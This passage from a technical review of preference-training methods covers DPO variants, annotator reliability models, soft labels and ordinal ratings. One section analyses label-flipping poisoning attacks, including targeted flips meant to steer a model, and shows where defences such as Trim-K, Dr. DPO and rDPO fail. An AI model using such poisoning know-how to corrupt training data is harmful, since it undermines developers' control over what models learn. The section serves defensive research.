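ROPO, Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO all assume that wrong labels are a minority and that a good model gives them low probability. Fujisawa and colleagues formalize the second assumption as a requirement that the true model give flipped labels a probability close to zero. This nearly holds for a pair with a true preference of 0.99, where the true model gives flipped labels an average probability of 0.02. That average rises to 0.18 in the running example and 0.48 for a true preference of 0.6, so a flipped label on a close pair looks like any other label.

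### Deliberate flips

An attacker can choose labels to reverse that don't look unusual. Yang and colleagues propose a defence against someone who reverses up to K labels to steer the trained model. They analyse a simple model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Reversing the label on a pair of answers changes that pair's gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the model has learned so far. The size of this change, the pair's impact, is the same whichever answer is labelled as better, so the attacker can't disguise it.

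Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest impact before training and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them weights that shrink exponentially the higher they rank by impact. Both methods limit the influence of the pairs on which a flipped label could do the most harm, without trying to identify which labels are flipped.

For N pairs, let T be the sum of the K largest impacts and δ the next largest. Yang and colleagues prove that no set of K flips can move Trim-K's average gradient further from that of DPO on clean labels than

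(Kδ + T) / N + Kδ / (N − K).

The first part of the bound is the harm from discarding good data, and the second is the harm from flips among the pairs that remain. But K flips can move the gradient of undefended DPO by at most T / N, which is always smaller than this bound. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that trimming is better than doing nothing, and the case for trimming depends on experiments.

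Yang and colleagues trained models with these losses on 160,000 pairs of Reddit answers and flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the pairs with the largest impact, and in a pattern designed to push the model towards a target. The table shows the divergence between each model's choices among 100 answers and those of a model trained with DPO on the clean labels (lower is better).

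| Method | Random flips | Largest impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| rDPO, correct rate | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| KLDPO | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. Against the targeted attack, it did worse than no defence because it discarded only 42% of the flipped pairs. Adding a penalty that held the model near its starting point brought Trim-K down to 0.118 against this attack, but the same penalty without trimming achieved 0.130, so most of the improvement came from the penalty.

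Dr. DPO and rDPO failed badly against the targeted attack. rDPO depends on label flips being random. Dr. DPO gives more weight to labels that the model fits easily. If enough of those are the attacker's, it favors them over the correct labels, which are then the unusual ones.

### A correct label that looks wrong

The same thing can happen without an attacker. Suppose a dataset contains thousands of questions about cleaning, and annotators usually prefer a direct recipe to an answer full of warnings. For a question about a blocked drain, one answer recommends pouring in bleach and then an acid cleaner, which releases chlorine gas. The other warns against doing this and explains why. The annotator correctly prefers the warning, but no other pair in the dataset covers this hazard.

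At the start of training every margin is 0, so this label has an ordinary weight. As the model learns to prefer direct recipes, it begins to contradict the label. If the margin reaches −4.60, the label pulls twice as hard in DPO as a label with a margin of 0. In ROPO it pulls 0.28 times as hard, and in Dr. DPO or Hölder-DPO, at the settings in the table, 0.04 times. ROPO's filter would probably discard it. As with the likelihood form, a label whose pull has been reduced this way can do little to correct the model.

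The danger is greatest for exceptions to a common pattern. A hazard that appears only once may still keep a margin near 0 and an ordinary weight if it resembles nothing else in the data.

IPO pulls harder than DPO on the exceptional label, which prefers a warning to a dangerous recipe, but it stops early. If the reference model was 100 times as likely to give the recipe as the warning, then at β = 0.5 the best IPO model for that label alone is still 37 times as likely to give it. Trim-K drops the pairs whose responses differ most in their features. A recipe and a warning against it probably differ more than two versions of a greeting do, so Trim-K drops that pair among the first, whatever probability the model assigns to its label.

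Giving the label little weight is reasonable if the model's confidence is justified. Suppose that one of the answers is definitely better, that 20% of labels are wrong, and that the model, before taking the label into account, is rightly 99% sure that the answer the annotator rejected is better. Then the label has only a 4% chance of being correct. But here the model's confidence comes from questions that didn't involve toxic gas. The loss depends only on the margin, so a misclick gets the same weight as a label from the one annotator who knew some chemistry.

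The damage would hardly show in win rates. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with 2,000 flipped labels and ten hazards of this kind, a loss that muted all 2,010 would look very successful. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can discard important prompts, such as one meant to reduce occupational discrimination.

A developer could send such pairs back for more labels instead of limiting their influence on training. If each new annotator independently errs 20% of the time, it takes four agreeing labels to outweigh a model that assigns 99% probability to the opposite answer. If annotators err only 1% of the time, one label makes the two answers equally likely to be better, and a second agreeing label makes the warning 99% likely to be the better answer.

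### Doubting the reward instead of the label

Fisch and colleagues address doubt about what the labels as a whole show people want, rather than whether a particular label is wrong. They start from several reward models, each a plausible account of those preferences, and train a language model to do well even when scored by the least favourable one.

The basic step is distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. For any two answers a and b, the loss is

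[r(a) − r(b) − h]²,

where r is the reward model's score. The margin thus has a finite target, as in IPO, but the target differs from pair to pair, and the pull grows with the distance from it. A reward model that has learned from many similar pairs can set a large target for a clear case and a small one for a close call.

The pessimistic version takes a set of reward models and looks for the language model with the largest worst-case improvement over the reference model, minus the usual penalty. Each reward model in the set has its own ideal language model, and Fisch and colleagues prove that the solution is whichever of these is closest to the reference. In practice, the loss distils from the reward model that the language model already matches best, and adds a penalty for moving away from the reference.

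Caution about labels reduces the influence of particular pairs and lets the model move freely on the rest, while caution about rewards limits its movement wherever plausible accounts of people's preferences differ. Reward caution preserves the effect of a rare label if the reward models have learned from it. If they disagree, it falls back on the reference model, which is safe only if the reference model is safe. In the drain example, suppose one reward model scores the warning 4.60 higher than the dangerous recipe and another scores it only 0.5 higher. If this were the only question, the pessimistic method would follow the second reward model because it requires less change. At β = 0.5, if the reference model was 100 times as likely to give the dangerous recipe as the warning, the trained model would still be 37 times as likely to do so, the same result as with IPO.

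The set of reward models also has to be the right size. If it is too small, it may not include a good model of what people want. If it is too large, every change to the language model will lower its score under at least one reward model, so training will leave the language model where it started.

Fisch and colleagues tested the method on data with a length bias. They trained a reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and treated its scores as the truth. After it relabelled every pair, the longer summary won in 61% of them. They selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time, in steps of 10 percentage points. For each set, they trained five more reward models on subsets in which the longer summary won 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80% of the time, so that the models favoured length to different degrees.

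When the longer summary won half the time or less, every method that used distillation beat both DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and the method with five reward models generally did best. These cases were harder because the model that supplied the true scores favoured longer summaries. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best, and it again significantly beat DPO and IPO. Adding the pessimistic penalty to DPO without distillation gave no advantage over the distilled methods, so having a separate reward model accounted for much of the benefit.

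The gains were small when the data had no bias. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the method with five reward models won 65.8% of comparisons against the model before preference training, and DPO won 64.2%. In direct comparisons between the two methods, the five-model method won 49.7% and DPO won 46.9%, with the rest tied.

Unlike in the other experiments, none of the labels was wrong by the researchers' standard. The researchers created the bias by choosing which pairs to include. They knew that the bias concerned length and built the five reward models to disagree about it. When the data favoured short summaries, the language model often learned from a reward model that favoured long ones. The researchers also tried using reward models saved at different points in a single training run, which required no knowledge of the bias, and found no improvement.

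## Models of how reliable each annotator is

The losses described so far treat a label the same way regardless of who gave it. If a dataset records who labelled what, a developer can estimate each annotator's reliability and trust some labels more than others. But measuring reliability seems to require the correct answers, which the developer doesn't have.

### Scoring annotators without the correct answers

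*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) considers medical records in which several observers may disagree about the same detail of a patient and nobody knows the true answer. Its model assumes that a true answer exists and gives each observer an error table, which lists how likely the observer is to record each answer for every possible true answer. The expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between using the recorded answers and current error tables to estimate how likely each answer is to be true, and re-estimating the tables using those probabilities in place of the truth.

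Three annotators and ten preference pairs are enough to show the steps. For simplicity, we give each annotator a single reliability, ρ, instead of a full table, and assume that the two answers in a pair start out equally likely to be better. In each pair, A is the answer Ana chose.

| Pairs | Ana | Ben | Cho |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | A | A | A |
| 6–7 | A | B | A |
| 8–9 | A | A | B |
| 10 | A | B | B |

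The first guess at the truth is the majority vote, which is A for the first nine pairs and B for the tenth. Ana matches this guess on nine pairs, and Ben and Cho match it on eight each, so their first reliability estimates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8.

The algorithm now weighs the votes. If annotators err independently, a vote adds log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) to the log-odds of the chosen answer. On pair 10, Ana's vote adds 2.20 for A, and the other two add 1.39 each for B. B leads by 0.58, so A has a probability of 0.36. Each annotator's new reliability is the average probability that their labels are correct. Ben's and Cho's fall to 0.76, mostly because the answer to pair 10 is now in doubt.

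| Round | Ana's reliability | Ben's and Cho's | Probability of A on pair 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Limit | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

In the fourth round, Ana's vote overturns the majority. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure".

The agreement rates explain this result. Ana agrees with each of the others on 70% of the pairs, while Ben and Cho agree with each other on only 60%. Two annotators who err independently agree with probability 1/2 + 2(ρ₁ − 1/2)(ρ₂ − 1/2), so three agreement rates give three equations for three unknown reliabilities. One solution is 0.95, 0.72 and 0.72. The other is 0.05, 0.28 and 0.28, which describes three people who are usually wrong. The labels fit both equally well, and the algorithm reaches the first only because it starts from the majority vote.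 (Ten pairs would also be far too few for a real estimate.)

A full error table gives more information about an annotator than a single reliability score. Suppose a safety rater passes 30% of harmful answers but flags only 2% of harmless ones. A flag from this rater multiplies the odds that an answer is harmful by 35, while a pass multiplies the odds that it is harmless by only 3.3. A single reliability of 0.84, the average of the rater's accuracy on harmful and harmless answers, would multiply the odds by 5.25 in both cases.

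*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested Dawid and Skene's method on simulated annotators who erred independently, with three, five or seven votes per item. The method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. The lead shrank to about three points without adversarial annotators and grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. A simpler rule, which increased an annotator's weight after each agreement with the consensus, barely beat majority vote. Most annotators agree with the consensus more often than not, so both experts and mediocre annotators gradually rose to the maximum weight.

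### Reliability for preference pairs

Dawid and Skene's model treats every pair as a separate item, so a comparison of A with B says nothing about a comparison of B with C. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added annotator reliability to the Bradley–Terry model, whose scores link such comparisons. In their method, Crowd-BT, the probability that an annotator labels A as better is

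ρ σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − ρ) σ(r(B) − r(A)).

This is the likelihood form from the discussion of corrected losses, with a separate flip rate, 1 − ρ, for each annotator. If ρ is 0.5, the formula gives a probability of one half whatever the scores are, so that annotator's labels have no effect. If ρ is near 0, each label counts as evidence for the other answer, so labels from someone who misread the instructions and always chose the worse answer are still useful. Chen and colleagues start every annotator's ρ at 1 and fit the scores first, on the assumption that most annotators are good. If that assumption is doubtful, they suggest testing each annotator on a few questions with known answers.

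Knowing which annotators make the errors can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose that in the running example half the labels come from annotators who never flip a label and half from annotators who flip 40% of them. The first group favours the better answer 90% of the time and the second 58%, which averages to the same 74% as before. With 100 labels, knowing each group's reliability would reduce the standard error of the corrected estimate from 7.3 percentage points to 4.2. Without that knowledge, the same precision would take 300 labels. Nearly all the information comes from the 50 labels given by the annotators who never flip.

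Crowd-BT assumes that an annotator is as likely to flip a label on a clear pair as on a close one. Models with a rationality parameter assume that errors become rarer as the difference in quality grows. The probability of choosing A is then

σ(λ[r(A) − r(B)]),

where λ is the annotator's rationality. At λ = 0 the annotator chooses at random, and a high λ means that even a small difference in quality decides the choice. The table compares two annotators who look the same on the running example.

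| True preference | Flips 20% of labels | Rationality of 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The two models differ mainly on the clearest pairs. The first fits an annotator who sometimes clicks without reading and so can misjudge even an obviously dangerous answer, while the second fits one who reads everything but has trouble with fine distinctions. The choice of model therefore affects how strongly the system learns to avoid the worst answers. Rationality also has no natural scale. Doubling every quality score and halving every λ leaves the predictions the same, so the developer has to fix the scale of one or the other.

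### RE-PO

Dawid and Skene's method needs several labels per pair, and most preference datasets have one. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the language model's own predictions in place of the missing labels. If the model gives the recorded preference a probability p = σ(h), and the annotator's reliability is ρ, then the probability that the label is correct is

w = pρ / [pρ + (1 − p)(1 − ρ)].

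A label is "correct" here if it wasn't flipped, so a minority choice counts as correct if it was recorded correctly. RE-PO trains on w as a soft label, then updates each annotator's ρ to the average w over all of that annotator's labels. In practice, it updates ρ after every small batch, moving it a tenth of the way towards the batch average.

Suppose the model's estimate already matches the true preference of 0.9 in the running example, and ρ is 0.8. Of 100 labels, the 74 that favour the better answer each get a w of 0.97, and the 26 that favour the worse one each get 0.31. The average is 0.80, so the update leaves ρ unchanged. The 26 values of 0.31 add up to 8, which is the number of genuine minority choices among those labels.

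At the start of training the margin is 0, so w equals ρ and RE-PO does the same as conservative DPO. When w later approaches 0 for a wrong label, the DPO loss still pulls the margin weakly in the label's direction, because w stays above σ(h) as long as ρ is above one half. Cao and colleagues write that the loss turns training towards the opposite answer in this case, but that doesn't hold for the DPO loss. The pull is exactly the same as in the likelihood form. RE-PO adds to that older loss a way of estimating each annotator's flip rate during training.

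Cao and colleagues prove that the updates converge to an annotator's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfectly calibrated model, whose probabilities already match people's true preferences and which therefore has nothing left to learn from the labels. If the model in the running example has instead learned from the flipped labels and predicts 0.74, its predictions match the labels without assuming any annotator errors, and the estimated reliability rises to 1. If it is overconfident and predicts 0.99, the estimate falls to 0.74. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to trust the wrong labels, though they saw no sign of this with the models they used.

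They also tested the estimates on labels with known errors. They took GPT-4o's labels on pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset as the truth, flipped increasing shares of them, and trained a model with half a billion parameters. The estimated reliability closely followed the true reliability. With two simulated annotators, the estimate fell for the one whose labels they flipped and stayed steady for the other. The flips were random, which is the kind of error the method assumes.

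The test with real annotators used MultiPref, whose training data come from 227 people. Models were scored on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model to judge answers and corrects for its bias toward long ones. RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B from 36.7% with DPO to 41.1%, and that of Mistral-7B from 28.8% to 31.8%. The gains were similar with a different judge.

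It isn't clear how much of this gain came from knowing who gave each label, because Cao and colleagues did not run a version on MultiPref with one reliability for everybody. On UltraFeedback-based data with no annotator identities, they treated all the labels as one person's work, and RE-PO still gained 3.3 points with Llama and 7.0 with Mistral. The larger gain depended on the settings. Mistral scored 35.5% when the starting reliability was 0.9 but only about 31% when it was 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, compared with 28.5% for DPO. (Another group's tests, which come up later, were less favourable to RE-PO.)

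Some of the labels that RE-PO rated as unlikely to be correct do look wrong. One prompt asked for the topic of a text about a film and told the model to reply with only a number. Both answers gave the right number but broke the rule by adding more text. The rejected answer added a short explanation, while the preferred one made up more problems and got several of them wrong. RE-PO estimated the probability that this label was correct at 0.037.

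### Estimating reliability before training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used Dawid and Skene's error tables for data with several labels per pair. Their method, RGPO, estimates the tables before any preference training, so the language model doesn't influence them. The tables have three categories, one for each answer and one for a tie. RGPO discards pairs for which a tie is the most probable category, labels the rest with the most probable winner, and weights each according to how far reliable annotators agree.

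When annotators are equally reliable, the weight falls only from 0.88 for a unanimous pair to 0.51 for a pair on which they split three to two. RGPO lowers the weight but leaves the target unchanged, so the best margin for the divided pair is still infinite.

On MultiPref, RGPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 35.6% with DPO to 38.3%. Without the agreement weights it reached 37.5%, and without the reliability estimates 35.8%, so most of the gain came from the estimates. Part of that gain may come from discarding more pairs, since 29% of pairs were ties under RGPO, compared with 12% under a plain majority vote. When Huang and colleagues dropped the pairs on which annotators had said they were least confident, the win rate reached only 36.1%. Results varied with the model and the benchmark. With Qwen2.5-7B, adding RGPO to DPO lowered the win rate on a set of harder questions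 from 78.2% to 77.1%.

An annotator's reliability score depends on the model that produced it as well as on the annotator. RE-PO puts most of the MultiPref annotators close to 1, with a tail of lower scores, while RGPO's average is 0.65. RE-PO can attribute a disagreement to the pair being close, in which case nobody made a mistake. RGPO assumes that every pair has a true winner or is truly a tie, so someone must be wrong whenever annotators disagree. It also counts a tie vote on a pair with a true winner as an error.

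An annotator's reliability score also depends on how many pairs they labelled. Huang and colleagues found that most of the MultiPref annotators who scored below 0.4 had labelled very few. Even when checked against known answers, someone with a reliability of 0.8 would get six or fewer out of ten right about one time in eight. HelpSteer2, the other dataset they used, doesn't identify annotators, so they used each label's position in the record instead. That would measure a person's reliability only if the same person always filled the same position.

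### Votes that are not independent

Adding log-odds is valid only if annotators' errors are independent given the correct answer. Suppose five annotators with reliability 0.7 prefer answer A, and one with reliability 0.9 prefers B. Under that assumption, each of the five votes for A adds 0.85, for a total of 4.24, against 2.20 for B, so A is better with probability 0.88.

Now suppose that the five annotators checked the same web page, and that it determined all their answers. Their five votes should then count as one, for 0.85, which makes the probability that B is better 0.79.

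Over many pairs, Dawid and Skene's algorithm not only counts the shared vote too often but also ranks the annotators in the wrong order. Five people who always make the same mistakes always agree with each other, so the algorithm treats their shared answer as the truth and estimates each one's reliability at close to 1. The better annotator agrees with them only 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) and gets a reliability of 0.66. More labels from the same six people would only increase the algorithm's confidence in this ranking.

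Unusually high agreement can reveal annotators who share mistakes. Two independent annotators with a reliability of 0.7 should agree on 58% of pairs, so if they agree on 90%, they probably share a source of error. But this check works only if the developer measures reliability on questions with known answers. If the developer estimates it from agreement instead, the shared mistakes raise the reliability scores and 90% agreement looks normal.

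Independence is also one of the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, the classical argument that a group of fairly competent judges becomes more accurate as it grows. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, write that the theorem's conditions rarely hold in practice, especially on political questions.

### One score for every subject

Giving each annotator a single reliability also treats that person as equally good at every subject. Suppose a doctor is right on 95% of medical pairs and 55% of pairs about poetry. If the doctor labels equal numbers of both, the overall reliability is 0.75. On a medical question, the doctor's vote then has a weight of 1.10 when it should have 2.94. Two independent colleagues with a reliability of 0.75 on medicine would outvote the doctor by 2.20 to 1.10, even though the doctor is more likely to be right.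 On poetry, the doctor's vote has more than five times the weight it should.

Liu and colleagues' statistical survey of preference training describes models in which an annotator's rationality varies with the type of question or depends on the annotator's background. Giving each annotator a separate score for each type of question leaves less data for each score. The MultiPref annotators labelled an average of about 184 pairs each. If those were divided evenly among ten subjects, each score would be based on about 18 pairs, and the standard error for a true reliability of 0.8 would be 9 percentage points even if the developer knew every correct answer.

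Difficulty causes a related problem, because an annotator who happens to get many close pairs will disagree with others more often than one who gets easy pairs. Huang and colleagues say that RGPO does not penalise such an annotator, because it estimates the reliabilities and the true preferences together. That seems too hopeful, since each error table in their model is the same for every pair, however difficult. Rationality models do better here because they assign a higher probability of error to close pairs.

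### When there is no single truth

Each of these models estimates a single preference from all the annotators' labels. Suppose that 70% of annotators always prefer the shorter of two answers, 30% always prefer the longer, and nobody misclicks. A model that learned the 0.7 share would predict seven labels in ten correctly. A reliability model can fit the data far better if it treats the shorter answer as always better and assigns 30% of the annotators a reliability near 0. Crowd-BT would then reverse the minority's labels, and the learned preference for the shorter answer would approach 1.

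If half of the pairs are factual questions on which everyone agrees, the minority match the majority half the time. The model then estimates their reliability at about 0.5, the same as for someone who clicks at random, and gives their labels no weight, even on the factual questions they got right. It marks the minority as unreliable more clearly when they are more consistent.

Cao and colleagues describe the annotators with RE-PO's lowest scores as noisy. Some of them may be careless, but RE-PO would give a low score to anyone who regularly contradicts its predictions, including someone with unusual but consistent tastes. This matters for MultiPref, because Zhang and colleagues traced most of its disagreements to taste or unclear prompts.

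One reply is to train on the share of annotators who chose each label, instead of trying to find a true label. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) did this for two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and rating whether chatbot conversations are safe. The table shows the correlation between the trained model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement.

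| Training labels | Sentence pairs | Chatbot safety |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Shares among 3 annotators | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Shares among 20 annotators | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Shares among all annotators (100 or 58) | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Uniform label smoothing on the sentence pairs did no better than using the majority label. According to the paper, models like Dawid and Skene's lose information about how people disagree. Vote shares keep that information, but they also include careless labels along with sincere ones, and few developers can pay for 20 labels per pair. Zhang and colleagues had a reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, which made it noticeably better at distinguishing disputed pairs from agreed ones.

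Goyal and colleagues separate taste from care by modelling both. They studied Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users rate short notes that correct misleading posts. Partisan raters are predictable, so an ordinary reliability model can mistake them for good judges. The existing system already explains part of each rating by how well the rater's political leaning matches the note's. Goyal and colleagues added one number per rater, for how closely the rest of that person's ratings follow the note's estimated quality:

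rating = average + rater's generosity + (rater's sensitivity × note's quality) + (rater's leaning × note's leaning) + error.

A rater with strong political views can therefore still be highly sensitive to quality. On 45 million ratings from before the 2024 US election, the new model needed 26 to 40% fewer ratings to match the old one's accuracy on notes with many ratings. No correct answers exist for these notes, so accuracy means closeness to the estimate from all the ratings. The method suits fact-checking, where the aim is to remove political leaning from the verdict. A chatbot developer, however, may want to learn that a user prefers long answers.

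Personalised reward models keep that information by predicting each annotator's choices separately. In one version that Liu and colleagues describe, the model scores an answer using the prompt, the answer and a description of the annotator, with parameters shared across all annotators. With enough data, such a model could learn that one person likes short answers and another long ones, without treating either as unreliable. To find careless annotators, the developer can ask some questions twice, as Liu and colleagues propose in their study of annotator monitoring, and the minority in this example would give the same answer both times.

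The developer still has to decide how to use the predictions. The assistant can write at length for a user known to like long answers, but if it has no information about the user and can send only one answer, it has to pick a length. Under the 70 to 30 split, the shorter answer will disappoint three users in ten.

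## Weighting data by the confidence people express

Annotators can express some of the doubt that a simple choice between two answers leaves out. Several people can vote on the same pair, one person can rate an answer "slightly" or "much" better, and annotators can mark a tie if the form allows it. The developer then has to decide whether this information should change the pair's training target or its weight.

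### A softer target or a lighter weight

Suppose three of four annotators prefer answer A. One developer trains towards a 0.75 probability that A is better. Another treats A as the definite winner but gives the pair a weight of 0.5, because A's two-vote lead is half the lead a unanimous vote would give. The table shows how strongly each method pushes up A's margin over the other answer.

| Margin h | Target 1, weight 1 | Target 1, weight 0.5 | Target 0.75, weight 1 |
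|---|---|---|---|
| −2.20 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 2.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

At a margin of 0, the two developers' models learn at the same speed. The soft target's push to widen the margin falls to zero at a margin of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and reverses beyond that, while the lighter weight halves the usual push at every margin but never reduces it to zero.

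The loss for a target of 0.75 equals half the loss for a definite label plus half the loss for a tie, which has a target of 0.5. Giving a definite label half weight includes only the first of these two terms.

Weights change the outcome when labels conflict. Suppose two similar pairs share one margin. If a label of weight 1 favours A and a label of weight 0.5 favours B, the best margin is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

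### Ties

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train reward models for generated video and argue that forcing annotators to choose between equally good videos adds a lot of noise. Five annotators agreed more when they judged single videos as pass or fail (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49) than when they compared two videos (0.35).

Lian and colleagues turn pass-or-fail judgments into ties. Two videos that both passed become a pair with a target of 0.5, which pulls their scores together. Without this, the reward model might give a few good videos extreme scores for some irrelevant feature, and a video generator would learn to reproduce that feature. They don't treat two failed videos as a tie, because one may be much worse than the other.

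"Tie" can mean that two responses are equally good or that the annotator couldn't tell which was better. Suppose someone with no medical training compares a safe dose with a dangerous one and calls a tie. A target of 0.5 would teach the model to be indifferent between them, so it is better to give the comparison a weight of 0, which keeps the model from learning anything from it. A target of 0.5 is right for a tie between two equally good greetings. A form with a single button for both cases doesn't record which one the annotator meant.

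### Geometric averaging

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) introduced GDPO, which starts from a soft label p̂ between 0.5 and 1, such as the share of votes for the preferred answer. It replaces the preferred answer's probability with π(a)^p̂ × π(b)^(1−p̂), a weighted geometric average of the two answers' probabilities, and does the reverse for the other answer. Most of the terms then combine, and the DPO loss becomes

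−log σ((2p̂ − 1)h).

GDPO is the same as ordinary DPO when p̂ = 1, and the pair has no effect when p̂ = 0.5. With three votes out of four (p̂ = 0.75), the push is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.18 at 1.10 and 0.12 at 2.20. The push shrinks as the margin grows, but the best margin is still infinite for any p̂ above 0.5, so p̂ acts more like a weight on the pair than a target for the margin.

The researchers wanted this. They argue that a model can match the frequencies of people's choices and still write worse answers, since a chatbot usually has to produce its single most probable answer. In their tests, cDPO with a separate target for each pair was the best on average at predicting which of two answers a judge would prefer, but it was worse than DPO at writing plans for everyday tasks such as seeing a film. (They ran cDPO at a β of 0.1, following earlier work on DPO. A lower β would have let it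 move further from the reference model.)

They also flipped some of the labels in the planning dataset. The table gives the win rate against plans by PaLM 2-L, a larger Google model.

| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 83.0% | 73.4% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 81.5% | 71.7% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 79.6% | 70.6% | 81.1% |

GDPO scored highest in every row, and the paper concludes that it mitigates noise. But its lead over DPO was 2.3 points without flipped labels and only 1.3 to 1.5 points with them, so GDPO was already better without noise and no more robust to it. Each figure comes from one training run and 861 test prompts. A version of PaLM 2-L supplied the soft labels and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't test confidence expressed by people.

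In another version of the test, the researchers replaced each soft label with its average over possible flips. At a 20% flip rate, this lowers GDPO's multiplier, 2p̂ − 1, by 40% for every pair, which is the same as lowering β from 0.3 to 0.18. A developer with exact vote shares and a known flip rate could fully undo this reduction by raising β to 0.5.

### Grades of preference

Many annotation forms have people rate how much better one answer is than another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three earlier ways to use these ratings in training. Meta's Llama 2 project subtracted a number m, set by the rating, from the margin h between the two answers' scores, making the loss −log σ(h − m). HelpSteer2 multiplied the loss by the rating, and Gunter and colleagues (2024) used the rating to set a soft target.

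| Stated strength | Llama 2: subtract | HelpSteer2: multiply by | Gunter: target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | – | 0.65 |

Only the targets give a single label a finite best margin. The subtracted term makes training widen the margin for longer when the preference is strong, and the margin can overshoot even with many labels. In the running example, 74 of 100 labels favour A and the true margin is 2.20. The best margin is 1.05 without the term and 3.62 with it, if every annotator rates their choice "significantly better". The names can also be misleading. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a "margin" of 1, 3 or 10 that actually multiplies the loss.

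Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose all these numbers by hand, with no account of how a person arrives at "slightly better". They use ordinal regression, an established statistical method for ordered categories. In their model, the annotator perceives the difference in quality with some random error and reports the category it falls into. Training learns the boundaries between categories along with the scores. If s is the score of A minus the score of B, and ζ is the lower boundary of a category favouring A, then

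P(A rated in that category or a stronger one) = σ(s − ζ).

Suppose the boundaries are 0.5 for "slightly better", 1.5 for "better" and 3 for "significantly better", with the negatives of these values for B. At a score difference of 2.20, the model predicts that 31% of annotators will call A significantly better, 36% better and 18% slightly better. Another 9% will call it a tie, and 6% will prefer B.

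A single label now has a finite best margin in most cases. This margin is the midpoint of the label's category, which is 0 for a tie, 1.0 for "slightly better" and 2.25 for "better". Only the top category still has an infinite best margin, because it has no upper boundary. Its loss is −log σ(s − 3), the same as Llama 2's.

On RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, the main version of the method averaged 84.3% with Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer2, compared with 80.2% for the best of the three older methods. Across three language models and two datasets, however, it beat all three older methods in only three of six cases. It predicted the exact strength rating for 30% of HelpSteer2 test pairs and came within one level on the seven-level scale for 73%.

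The ordinal model's clearest gain was that its mistakes were smaller. When it ranked a pair wrongly, the average margin was 0.50 points, compared with 3.83 for a standard Bradley–Terry model. Part of this gap may come from a difference in scale, because the ordinal model's training penalises large boundaries, which also keeps its scores small.

Afsharrad and colleagues then corrupted the HelpSteer2 ratings, either by shifting them one level up or down with equal probability or by replacing them with random ones. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

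| Ratings changed | Shifted one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

The shifts mostly cancel out because their direction was random, although the paper calls them systematic. A shift of one level also never turns a preference for A into a preference for B, since "slightly better" becomes at worst a tie. The test is therefore weak evidence about what happens when annotators consistently exaggerate or favour the wrong answer. Randomly replacing half the ratings is a harsher test. It reverses about 21% of the preferences and turns another 7% into ties, and accuracy fell by 8.6 points.

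### Does confidence go with being right?

All these methods assume that people are more often right when they express a stronger preference. Suppose two pharmacists call the answer with the correct dose slightly better, and a confident non-expert calls the wrong one significantly better. Counting votes gives the correct answer 0.67. Averaging Gunter's targets gives it 0.52, and HelpSteer2's multipliers give it 0.40, because one label of weight 3 outweighs two of weight 1. The ordinal model, with the boundaries above, gives a margin of −0.09, which is close to no preference.

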